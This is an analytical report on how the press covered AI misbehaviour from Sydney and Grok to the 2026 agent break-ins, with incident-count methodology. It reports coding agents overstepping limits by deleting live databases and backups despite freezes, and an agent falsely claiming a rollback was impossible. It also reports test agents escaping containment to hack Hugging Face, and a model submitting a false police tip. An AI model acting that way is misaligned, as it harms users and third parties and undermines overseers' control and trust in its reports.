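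xAI also acted faster than Microsoft once the trouble was public. It took Grok's text replies offline about seven hours after the Steinberg post, while Microsoft waited ten days from the launch of Bing Chat to limit conversations. The delays aren't quite comparable, because Microsoft was dealing with scattered private transcripts and xAI with a public spectacle on its owner's own network. Nor was speed the same as caution. Microsoft restricted its product for months, but xAI had Grok 4 on the market the next day.

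Official responses differed even more. Sydney had led to no known investigation and only a belated mention in Congress. This was partly because the DSA's duties only began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, so Poland could not have used them against Bing Chat that February. It was also partly because Grok had insulted heads of government and praised Hitler, and Sydney had done neither. The comparison therefore can't rule out some habituation, but it doesn't suggest that officials had stopped caring about chatbots' behavior by 2025.

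Critics could point to earlier misbehavior by Grok and other chatbots. The senators cited the May remarks as evidence of "a pattern of antisemitism," and The Intercept grouped Grok with Tay and two other chatbots with a history of bigoted replies. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the toxic posts did not surprise him. Mowshowitz reacted with much the same mixture of amusement and worry as he had to Sydney's transcripts in 2023. He collected the jokes, wrote that the Hitler posts seemed "extremely bad," and treated Grok's third and worst such episode as a reason to be more suspicious of xAI.

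## Did later database deletions by coding agents get less notice than Replit's, or notice only in smaller outlets?

Later deletions did not consistently get less notice than Replit's. The PocketOS deletion of April 2026, nine months after Replit's, was covered by international and daily news outlets as well as the technology press. Several smaller cases were covered mostly by specialist outlets, but one of them happened within days of Replit's, too soon for people to have grown tired of the subject.

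### Lemkin's experiment with Replit

Replit sells a service for "vibe coding," in which users describe the software they want in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin used it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software founders, and posted about his progress on X. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. According to SaaStr, he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters to respect a code freeze, meaning no changes to the code.

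At the time, Replit kept development work and live data in one database, so an agent working on the app could also destroy the live data. The agent then generated a false statement that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that a rollback was impossible. The Stack, a technology trade publication, pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that could undo the change.

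Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on July 20, two days after Lemkin announced the loss. The local news site SFist reported that he called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also promised easier restoration and a mode that would let the agent plan without changing anything. Lemkin called these "mega improvements" and kept using the product, although SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

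Replit confirmed the deletion and the recovery, but much of the rest of the story comes from Lemkin or from text the agent produced when he questioned it. The record counts and the explanation that it had "panicked" appear in the agent's messages. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* explained that such messages are weak evidence because a model asked for its reasons produces a statistically plausible excuse. The Stack noted that Lemkin had not posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also doubted that a hastily built test project should be called "production," the industry's word for software in live use.

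News reports didn't always preserve these doubts. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) attributed the claim of a deletion to Lemkin in its opening sentence, but its headline presented both the deletion and the faked data as facts.

### Who got the blame

Lemkin's posts set off what The Stack called "a furious debate about who, or what, is at fault." The Stack criticized Lemkin most, for believing the agent instead of reading the manual, and dismissed the affair as overblown. In Gizmodo, Gil focused on the agent's "rogue" and "deceptive" behavior. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025), in California Insider, also emphasized the attempt to hide the damage.

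Other writers took the episode as a warning about vibe coding in general, as in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Lemkin told Fortune that vibe-coded apps would eventually be ready for many commercial uses but were "not quite there today." A University of Alicante blog post, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, quoted a calmer article, which said the failure was not catastrophic and the danger was users overestimating their agents.

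Developers were often unsympathetic. The technology columnist Steven Vaughan-Nichols (2025) wrote "Wow. Just wow." But one person replying to a copy of the column on a forum responded to a mention of spending $8,000 a month by saying that this would pay for an actual programmer. Readers of Tom's Hardware asked why the agent had access to live data, and why AI companies added obvious safeguards only after something had gone wrong.

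### The deletions that followed

A few days after Replit's deletion, Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that users direct by typing commands, deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, who was trying it out. Vanlightly, a software blogger, saw the same weakness in both agents, which had each broken something and then failed to repair it. The Gemini case otherwise attracted little attention. The AI Incident Database has five reports on the Replit case, *Incident 1152*, and only one on the Gemini case, which it lists as a similar incident.

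In March 2026 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 2.5 years of data belonging to Alexey Grigorev, founder of the online community DataTalks.Club, while moving his website to a new server. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and removes computing infrastructure, and its commands deleted both the live system and its backups, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026).

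The PocketOS deletion followed on April 24. The agent used an access key from a file unrelated to its task. Raj reported in *Claude's AI agent goes rogue, deletes firm's entire database in 9 seconds*, for India's Business Standard, that PocketOS had created the key only to manage web domains and that the hosting provider, Railway, did not ask for confirmation. Railway kept the backups on the same volume as the live data, so a single command deleted both.

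Jer Crane, the founder, still had a three-month-old copy. He spent hours helping customers rebuild their more recent bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Later that week, Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, and had broadened its policy of holding deletions for 48 hours. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reported only an estimated loss of three months of data.

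Crane seems to have worried that people would find the story too familiar. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted as lifeof_jer, he urged reporters to look beyond "the surface story (AI deleted some data, oops)" to his suppliers' failures. The post reached 6.5 million views on X, according to Notebookcheck. Crane blamed Railway more than the agent and said his company had set up its tools exactly as the vendors recommended, the Australian magazine Information Age reported.

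Many developers blamed the founder anyway. One commenter on Tom's Hardware wrote that the founder must have read similar stories and was responsible for his own data and backups. A commenter on The Daily WTF, a site about bad software, was puzzled by how readily people forgave AI. He argued that a junior developer who had searched for a stray key and wiped a database without asking would have been fired or at least mocked.

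### Shock and lessons in access control

Practical advice about access appeared in the first week of the Replit story, while people were still shocked. On July 22, 2025, Lemkin warned that anyone using agents must "100% understand what data they can touch."

Press coverage still expressed shock at the PocketOS deletion. Cape Argus (2026), a South African newspaper, called the agent's reply "chilling" and compared it to a line from *The Terminator*. Euronews (2026) was more amused, adding "Whoopsy!" to its summary. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explained to a general audience how an agent with access to live systems could turn a wrong guess into a business disaster.

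Specialist writers more often treated the PocketOS deletion as one of a series. HotHardware said it was neither an isolated case nor the most severe, and the newsletter AI Eng Simplified counted it as at least the third major public incident in under a year. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* concluded that such failures were "not edge cases but recurring risks" and recommended more than one layer of authorization for dangerous actions. Jacobs's TechSpot article, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, traced the failure to the access PocketOS had given the agent, while Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* stressed Railway's part in destroying the backups.

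The Daily WTF expressed weariness most clearly. Its writer found the danger "not even interesting as a warning," because people who take such risks already know about them and assume they will be spared. The site still covered PocketOS at length, because a poorly supervised agent was only one of many things that had gone wrong there.

Organizations outside the software industry then cited the case. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, included it among cautionary tales about agents, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation used it in advice on working with coding agents.

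The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) collected complaints from several developers in July 2026 and noted that OpenAI had warned of such risks. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 treated a live database as a test one and deleted it, and backups restored only part of the data. Antipov's report for the Russian security site SecurityLab, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), presented the incident as a lesson in the dangers of unlimited permissions.

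In September, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 working files from the computer of a developer who had told it to work only on copies. The folder it was clearing contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. According to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, the agent followed them and emptied the real folders. The developer's Reddit post drew more than 1,400 comments in five days, and most of them faulted him for not taking basic precautions such as keeping a remote backup.

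TechRadar treated this case in opposite ways. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) carried the summary "A classic case of FAFO," slang for bringing trouble on oneself. Another TechRadar piece, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, called the case a "terrifying warning about AI agents" in its headline. SC Media UK's headline, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, read like an ordinary bug report. The trade press had become more matter-of-fact since Replit, but writers for wider audiences could still find a deletion frightening.

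### Where the stories ran

The known coverage doesn't fit a shift of such stories to niche outlets, which would have put Replit in general news and PocketOS mainly in trade publications and newsletters.

SFist drew on reports by the technology magazine PCMag and by SFGate, another local news site. The AI Incident Database's five reports on Replit come from Tom's Hardware, The Register, India's Economic Times and two cybersecurity sites, Cybernews and The Cyber Express. In the technology press, PC Gamer also covered PocketOS, and The Verge ran a short note, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*.

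| Type of outlet | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General news and popular science | SFist, SFGate, Athrappully in California Insider | Euronews, Cape Argus, Live Science |
| Business | Fortune, The Economic Times | Raj in Business Standard, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
| Technology and trade | Tom's Hardware, The Register, Gil in Gizmodo, PCMag, The Stack, TechTarget, Cybernews, The Cyber Express | Tom's Hardware, The Verge, HotHardware, Jacobs in TechSpot, Computing, Notebookcheck, Information Age, PC Gamer |
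| Newsletters and blogs | Vanlightly, *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* | AI Eng Simplified, The Daily WTF |

These lists are incomplete, especially for general news about Replit, so they can't establish that PocketOS was covered more widely. They do show that outlets outside the specialist press still covered a similar deletion nine months later.

Tom's Hardware allows a closer comparison because the same editor, Mark Tyson, wrote its main article on each case. The two articles are about equally long, and both headlines use the phrase "goes rogue." The PocketOS article acknowledges that this was not the first such deletion, but the site gave PocketOS more space overall because it also reported the recovery. The Verge gave PocketOS only a few sentences, which warned that some details came from the chatbot itself and ended with the remark that "everyone is vibe coding once again." Without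 a comparable Verge article on Replit, that brevity can't be taken as a sign of declining interest.

Outlets could also cover the story with little reporting of their own. Crane's post already included a nine-second deletion and a quotable confession, and much of the coverage retold it in his words. Headlines could name Claude, too. Replit's agent had also run on Claude models, according to The Stack, but the 2025 headlines named Replit.

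Replit and PocketOS alone can't rule out that the press lost interest as deletions recurred, since the greater harm at PocketOS may have made up for it. Two cases closer in severity provide a second check. Gemini CLI in July 2025 and Claude Code in September 2026 each deleted one person's files, without cutting off any paying customers. The later case got more notice, with two TechRadar articles and coverage on 24tv.ua, a Ukrainian news site. It also involved far more valuable work than the Gemini case, in which Gupta had only been experimenting, and the agent break-ins disclosed in summer 2026 may have made editors readier to run it. But if deletions were simply losing their interest with repetition, a single developer's lost files should have had trouble getting into the news by then.

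## Why did the agent break-ins disclosed in 2026 draw so much more attention?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an OpenAI test of their hacking ability. Anthropic then searched its records and found three cases, and Meta disclosed another on August 6, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on AI policy written that day.

These disclosures are the strongest challenge to the idea that the reaction to AI misbehavior has waned. They became national news within days, even though they followed three years of chatbot scandals and a year of deleted databases. A press that had tired of the subject would be expected to give them modest coverage. In September, after a researcher's resignation, the subject also reached people who rarely follow technology news.

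### The first weeks

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement, but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. On July 21, OpenAI said the agents were its own and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). Most of the national coverage seems to have come after OpenAI's announcement. CNBC and the television station ABC7 were among those that ran the story. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* observed that the national media mostly kept to OpenAI's version of events.

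Two members of Congress had presented a bill by July 23. The next day, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. On July 28, Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) described the hack as the warning that security teams had been dreading. A day later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared the two companies' openness. More than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition on the pace of AI development, according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

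*Rogue AI Is the New Normal* (Dragu, 2026) appeared in the right-wing magazine The New American two days after OpenAI's announcement. Its summary repeated the company's word "unprecedented," which suggests alarm at a trend more than boredom with it, although the headline alone could be read as weary.

The story lasted through August. On August 3 a House subcommittee and 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. On August 26 the company published its own technical account, calling the break-in a "warning shot," and METR's count of the agents involved made the attack look much larger than it had in July. The press and officials had reacted strongly well before any researcher resigned.

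### The September wave

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." The Wall Street Journal reported the story exclusively that evening, according to The Daily Wire. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that Coxon's post on X drew more than 170 million views and that CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed him. The singer Sheryl Crow mentioned his departure on Instagram, and the celebrity news site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction.

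Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, to much smaller audiences. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the view counts. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which warned that "the world is in peril," drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. View counts overstate the number of people reached, because one person can view a post several times, but repeat views can't account for so large a gap.

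Coxon also had support that the others lacked. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus Williams, who monitors agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% unless there was stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved like those in the July attack could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

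The earlier incidents "on their own didn't capture the world's attention," according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. That is fair to say of the general public, but the press and Congress had been occupied with the Hugging Face attack since July. The break-ins probably helped Coxon's warning spread. Lambert (2026) argued in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that this attack and OpenAI's advances in mathematics had made outsiders more ready to care about AI. Anthropic also disclosed a fourth break-in during the week of the resignation.

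Lichtenberg adds another explanation, the "availability cascade" described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. Chance can also play a part, because an early post may happen to reach a few influential accounts. The size of the September wave is therefore good evidence that people were paying attention, but not that Coxon was right.

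### Small incidents in October, and the months after

By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Parekh (2026) wrote in the newsletter post *AI* that such cases had been one-off stories a few months earlier but now felt "like a flood."

In one of the October stories, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website on July 18. The model was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it claimed to have seen someone who matched a description. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to detectives.

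The tip still became national news when Anthropic disclosed it on October 9. The company said the tip and the other cases in the same report "had minimal real-world impact." The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reported that the police were angry, partly because Anthropic found the tip on September 28 but didn't tell them until October 7, more than two months after it was sent. Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reported that the city planned to look into further regulation.

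The Associated Press presented a false tip about a murder as the "latest example" of AI models acting in unintended ways, and included it in a timeline of such events that ABC News carried. The tip would have been a good story in any year. But after repeated incidents, at least in those weeks, editors could more easily publish a small, harmless case because they could treat it as part of a larger story.

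ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) includes failed attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada in May and June, before the Hugging Face attack. The research lab Transluce did not report them to the Canadian government until September 28. Some of the autumn's news was therefore about earlier misbehavior that companies and researchers had only recently started looking for.

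More news followed on November 16, when California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other alleged incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly reported only 27, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these claims. If they are correct, most of the incidents could not have made the news earlier because OpenAI had not made them public.

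That month, people also suspected AI of causing failures it had apparently not caused. After outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a technology contact thought superintelligence might be responsible. Investigations pointed to ordinary faults, such as a router installation and a software bug. A cabinet member would have been unlikely to repeat such a theory on television if the public had stopped thinking about rogue agents.

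Attention has probably fallen since its September peak, because no later story is known to have reached as many people as Coxon's post. But it had not collapsed by the end of November, when Hindustan Times was still covering the July attack at length, after the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned at the newspaper's conference that similar losses of control could happen in financial markets.

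### What the companies did

At first, the attack did not seem to slow OpenAI down. Axios reported that Sam Altman, its chief executive, was in Washington in the last week of July to argue for a quick release of the company's latest model, which had taken part in the break-in. In August the company said it was isolating its tests more strictly, limiting agents' internet access and increasing monitoring.

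These measures did not prevent another escape on September 20, when an agent in a training run got out of its test environment and reached an outside chatbot. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours, until human reviewers stepped in. Later that month the company disclosed that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. The next day it announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models, the second such pause since July by Parekh's count. It then delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

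Anthropic stopped the automated testing that had produced the Philadelphia tip and added a check for future tests. It also said it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. In November OpenAI announced it would let four outside organizations, including METR and Transluce, study its internal systems, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. One of the four, Apollo Research, may examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material.

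In 2026 the developers kept announcing that the problem was unsolved, and each pause or delay gave reporters a new story even without a new incident. Microsoft and xAI, by contrast, had resumed expanding their products within days of the Sydney and Grok episodes.

### Did the press overreact?

In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology journalist Bode (2026) accused the press of "a foamy, hysterical froth" over Coxon's claims. He argued that talk of extinction distracted people from a more immediate danger, the collapse of the regulators that should restrain technology companies. He accepted that automated hacking had become frighteningly fast. His complaint is stronger against the September stories about human extinction, which rested on researchers' opinions, than against those about the break-ins, which were real events. He also portrayed Coxon as predicting that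 software would become conscious, but Coxon spoke to CBS News about intelligence, saying that an advanced system would be "smart enough to kill us."

The wording of the coverage also drew criticism. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli compared the agents to a child who connects an iPad to a hotel's Wi-Fi because the password follows a pattern the child already knows. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment. She noted that the Associated Press had warned journalists in September that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand." The comparison helps counter the idea that the agents were rebelling, but it understates the event, because the agents broke into another company's servers.

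Headlines about rogue AI also shift blame from the company to its models. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." Klonick, a law professor, thought the company had turned an admission of failure into an advertisement for its models' power. She called this "criti-hype," the historian Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that OpenAI's statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second." The computer scientist Cal Newport had made a similar charge in June, before the break-ins. On Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he accused AI leaders of "doom trolling."

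OpenAI may well have gained from the first week's coverage, but any gain is harder to see by November, when the company had delayed a product and was facing lawsuits from California and a nonprofit. Klonick herself rejected the idea that OpenAI had staged the break-in for publicity. Some AI enthusiasts accused Coxon of joining a coordinated plot to bring in regulation that would favor the largest companies. He said he had decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Those people, some of them at groups with funders tied to the effective altruism movement, quickly spread his statements. This is evidence of organized promotion, but not of a plan by the companies.

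Other critics thought the response was too weak. Understanding AI expected that nobody would force the AI labs to change their practices in the following months, because Congress was leaving for a long recess and a treaty with China looked unlikely. Klonick noted that most existing and proposed rules don't cover a company's internal tests, where the July attack began. She wanted mandatory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to outsiders, and thought that a "kill switch" law addressed the wrong problem. Science and Culture, in a round-up of October's AI news, complained that there was little discussion of legal liability. These critics do not necessarily contradict Bode, since coverage can give extinction too much attention while neglecting liability.

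### Why these cases and not earlier ones

Several AI-assisted hacks had become public in the nine months before July. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that they received little lasting attention.

| Case | Who was behind it | Outside victims | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | Chinese state hackers using Claude | Yes | Front-page coverage that soon faded |
| Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | An attacker using Claude and ChatGPT | Nine agencies | Little coverage |
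| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A model under test at Anthropic | None reported | Little notice |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents under test at OpenAI | Hugging Face | National news and letters from officials |

Harm to real victims can't explain the difference by itself. The attacker in Mexico stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims, whereas Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. A model acting on its own can't fully explain it either, because Mythos Preview had already broken out of its test environment and posted on public web pages without instruction.

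The essay suggests that the attention depended partly on who disclosed an incident and how prominently. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the summer's break-ins themselves and stressed their importance. The Mythos escape appeared deep in a 244-page technical document, and the details of the Mexican case came from lesser-known security firms. But prominent disclosure was not sufficient, since Anthropic had also publicized the GTG-1002 case and interest in it faded within about a month.

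The Hugging Face attack stood out because an OpenAI model had attacked a real company without any human telling it to, and OpenAI admitted this. The hacks in Mexico and by the Chinese group had human culprits, so reporters could treat them as crime or espionage with a new tool. The Mythos escape had no known victim. The Hugging Face attack was also technically more serious than Anthropic's cases, because OpenAI's model had found and exploited a previously unknown flaw.

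A rise in the number of incidents explains less of the attention. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK organization that tracks reports of AI systems escaping control, counted 11.3 incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7. That was only about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March, which drew far less coverage. The number of companies involved probably mattered more, because once Anthropic and Meta were involved as well as OpenAI, it was difficult to dismiss the attack as one laboratory's mistake.

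Politics made the audience more receptive. By spring 2026, most Americans opposed the data centers that AI requires, according to the polls Lichtenberg cites, and congressional elections were due in November. Yet Sharma's warning appeared in February, just as opinion was turning, and reached few people, which suggests that hostility to data centers was not enough to draw wide attention without the break-ins. The elections may have encouraged politicians to speak, but they can't have been the main cause of the attention, because the press took up the story more than three months before the vote and California filed its suit about two weeks after it.

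## Has news coverage of AI misbehavior fallen?

Total coverage has grown. The number of reported AI incidents rose every year from 2022 to 2025, while their share of all AI news stayed about level or fell slightly. These figures don't show whether each new failure gets fewer stories than a similar one did before. The months of news about the Hugging Face attack don't show this either, because one very large story can interrupt a long decline.

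### Count, share and articles per episode

Let H be the number of articles about AI misbehavior or harm in some period, A the number of all articles about AI in that period, and E the number of episodes that the H articles cover. Then:

- Coverage count = H
- Coverage share = H / A
- Articles per episode = H / E

Growth in AI news overall raises the number of stories about AI misbehavior, even if editors treat each failure as they did before. Measuring those stories as a share of all AI news corrects for this growth.

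The monthly count of articles about AI misbehavior can rise while their share of all AI coverage falls. In an invented example, the count rises from 100 to 350, or 3.5 times as many, while the share falls from 5.0% to 4.5%. All AI coverage must then have grown to 3.9 times its earlier size, from 2,000 articles (100 / 0.05) to about 7,800 (350 / 0.045). Readers would come across far more stories about AI going wrong, but these would make up slightly less of what they read about AI.

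The number of articles per episode is the closest measure of habituation, and it can fall while the total number of articles rises. If 2,000 articles covered 100 episodes in one year and 3,500 covered 350 episodes a few years later, the total would rise by 75% but the average would fall from 20 articles per episode to 10. That drop would not prove that editors had grown tired of the subject, because the later year might include many trivial cases that lower the average.

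### How the OECD's monitor counts

AIM, the OECD's automatic monitor, draws on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event," according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. About 1,000 events a day carry tags for AI or related subjects, such as facial recognition. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to harm. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, in which an AI system led to actual harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The models also label each article separately, and AIM gives the event the most common label among its articles.

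The hazard category includes many entries unrelated to AI misbehavior. On November 13, 2026, the 17 entries at the top of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* included a new Israeli cruise missile, a funding round for a German drone-software company and a US central banker's warning about jobs. Many of the others were about people using AI to commit fraud or spread false images. At most four concerned systems doing something their makers or users did not want. Those four covered chatbots that recommended fake shops, police face-recognition software that picked out the wrong people, Instagram's promotion of misogynistic posts, and a lawsuit over cyberattacks by AI systems.

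AIM also gives every entry the same weight. A few days earlier the OECD had listed the case of William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor whose lecture notes and syllabus Anthropic's Claude deleted during a routine editing task. He recovered the files, but the case counts as one incident, the same as the PocketOS deletion, which disrupted service for more than a day. News outlets covered Baude's case 16 months after the Replit incident, a small sign that editors would still run a story about a harmless deletion, at least when it happened to a prominent professor.

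The size of the count is also uncertain. The OECD's description of its method gives an average of about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another, which would be 1% and 3% of 1,000 AI events. AIM's total rose by about 76 between November 12 and 13, which fits neither average, although a one-day change may include a backlog.

### Has the share fallen or stayed the same?

In January 2026, at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in Singapore, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was increasing but that their rate, relative to all the AI events it detected, "remains stable." In November, however, the OECD wrote on AIM's front page that incidents had "actually gone down as a share of all AI news."

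The two accounts probably describe nearly the same trend. Both compare incidents with all AI events, and neither gives a figure. A drop as small as the one in the invented example could be called either a decline or stability. The periods may also differ, since the sentence on the front page is undated and could be older or newer than the talk. Incidents' share of AI events was probably about level, or slightly down, by the beginning of 2026. Neither account supports a collapse in coverage or the common impression that AI news has become dominated by things going wrong.

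AIM identified incidents with older machine-learning techniques until November 2024, when it switched to language models. The OECD has been relabeling its older entries with the new method to make the series consistent. Until it finishes, a fall of a few tenths of a percentage point in the share might come from the change of method.

The rise in the absolute count is too large for that to explain. Zero Hedge's *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket* reproduces a chart that the data company Statista made from AIM's records. It shows monthly reports rising from about 50 in early 2020 to more than 200 in early 2024 and nearly 500 in January 2026. It is unclear whether the chart covers all of AIM's entries or only those involving AI-generated content, so it is a rough guide at best, but it is consistent with the OECD's own statement that the number is rising.

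A steady share is some evidence against a general loss of interest. AI news has expanded to include company earnings, data centers, jobs and elections, but according to the OECD's figures these topics have not crowded out stories about harm to any great extent. The evidence is limited because AIM's share is based on events rather than articles. A chatbot scandal with hundreds of articles and a local fraud with two each count as one event, so the share could hold steady while coverage of the typical incident shrank.

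### Some harms gained ground and others lost it

The overall share also doesn't show how the mix of themes changed. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage over time. The themes include synthetic media (AI-generated images, sound and video), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The paper finds that some themes' shares increased, some rose and then fell, and some declined.

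A theme's share of the coverage can fall while the number of stories about it grows, because a larger share for one theme leaves less for the others. If privacy stories doubled while deepfake stories quadrupled, for example, privacy could seem to be getting less coverage.

The intermittent pattern is the most relevant to habituation. If people simply got used to a type of failure, its coverage would decline and stay low. A theme that returns after a quiet period suggests that attention depends on recent events, and that a new kind of victim or a worse outcome can revive it. Themes defined by the type of harm can't show much more than this, because they group different kinds of incidents together. "Cyberattacks", for example, would cover both the criminals who use AI to break into computers and the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

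### What the AI Incident Database can and can't measure

People submit news reports to the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a web form, and editors review them and attach them to numbered incidents. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, found that the database's reports of incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the previous year's by October. In May, June and July 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) added 148 incidents, about 49 a month. AIM adds far more, partly because it detects articles automatically and includes hazards.

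Growth in AIID partly reflects the work of the people who run it. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in AIID as of March 2025. They warn that the database is not a representative record of AI harm. It depends on what the media publish, which tends to be surprising or controversial, and only a small fraction of that reaches the database, almost all in English. Like AIM, AIID also includes much besides misbehaving chatbots and agents, such as a group of 41 Tesla crashes and another of 44 scams, nearly all using deepfakes.

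The number of reports attached to each incident in AIID, which ranges from 1 to 58 and averages about five, is an unreliable measure of attention. AIID's founders expected it to show how much interest an incident aroused, because they assumed that many people would each submit a report. Richards and colleagues found that a single prolific submitter often supplies most of the reports on an incident. One such submitter told the researchers that the search ended when new articles stopped adding anything interesting, or when time ran out.

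Leaving out repeated accounts would distort any study of waning coverage. Fifty newspapers that reprinted the same account of a deleted database might add only one or two reports, while ten articles with different details might add ten. The number of reports is therefore closer to a measure of how much new information the coverage contained. It could also fall because a volunteer had grown tired of a type of incident, even if newspapers were still covering it.

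Large differences between incidents in the number of reports are probably still meaningful. Richards and colleagues looked at three incidents with unusually many responses from victims, lawmakers and others, and found that they also had considerably more reports because they had caused public controversy.

The editors of the AI Incident Database know that the incidents they record depend on press coverage. In their review of February to April 2026, they wrote that deepfake scams remained prominent in their records because they were prominent in the news (AI Incident Database, 2026). They also noted "a pronounced cluster of agentic AI incidents." This was months before the break-ins became public, so the press was evidently already reporting on agents' mistakes more often.

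### Comparing four episodes

The AI Incident Database lists 34 reports on Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, including Reuters' *X removes posts by Musk chatbot Grok after antisemitism complaints* (2025). It lists far fewer for the two database deletions. The Hugging Face attack had 12 by July 30, 2026, nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

| Episode | Reports in AIID | Known entries in AIM |
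|---|---|---|
| Grok, July 2025 | 34 | 2 |
| Replit, July 2025 | 5 | 1 |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | 3 | 1 |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | 3 on July 24, 12 on July 30 | 8 |

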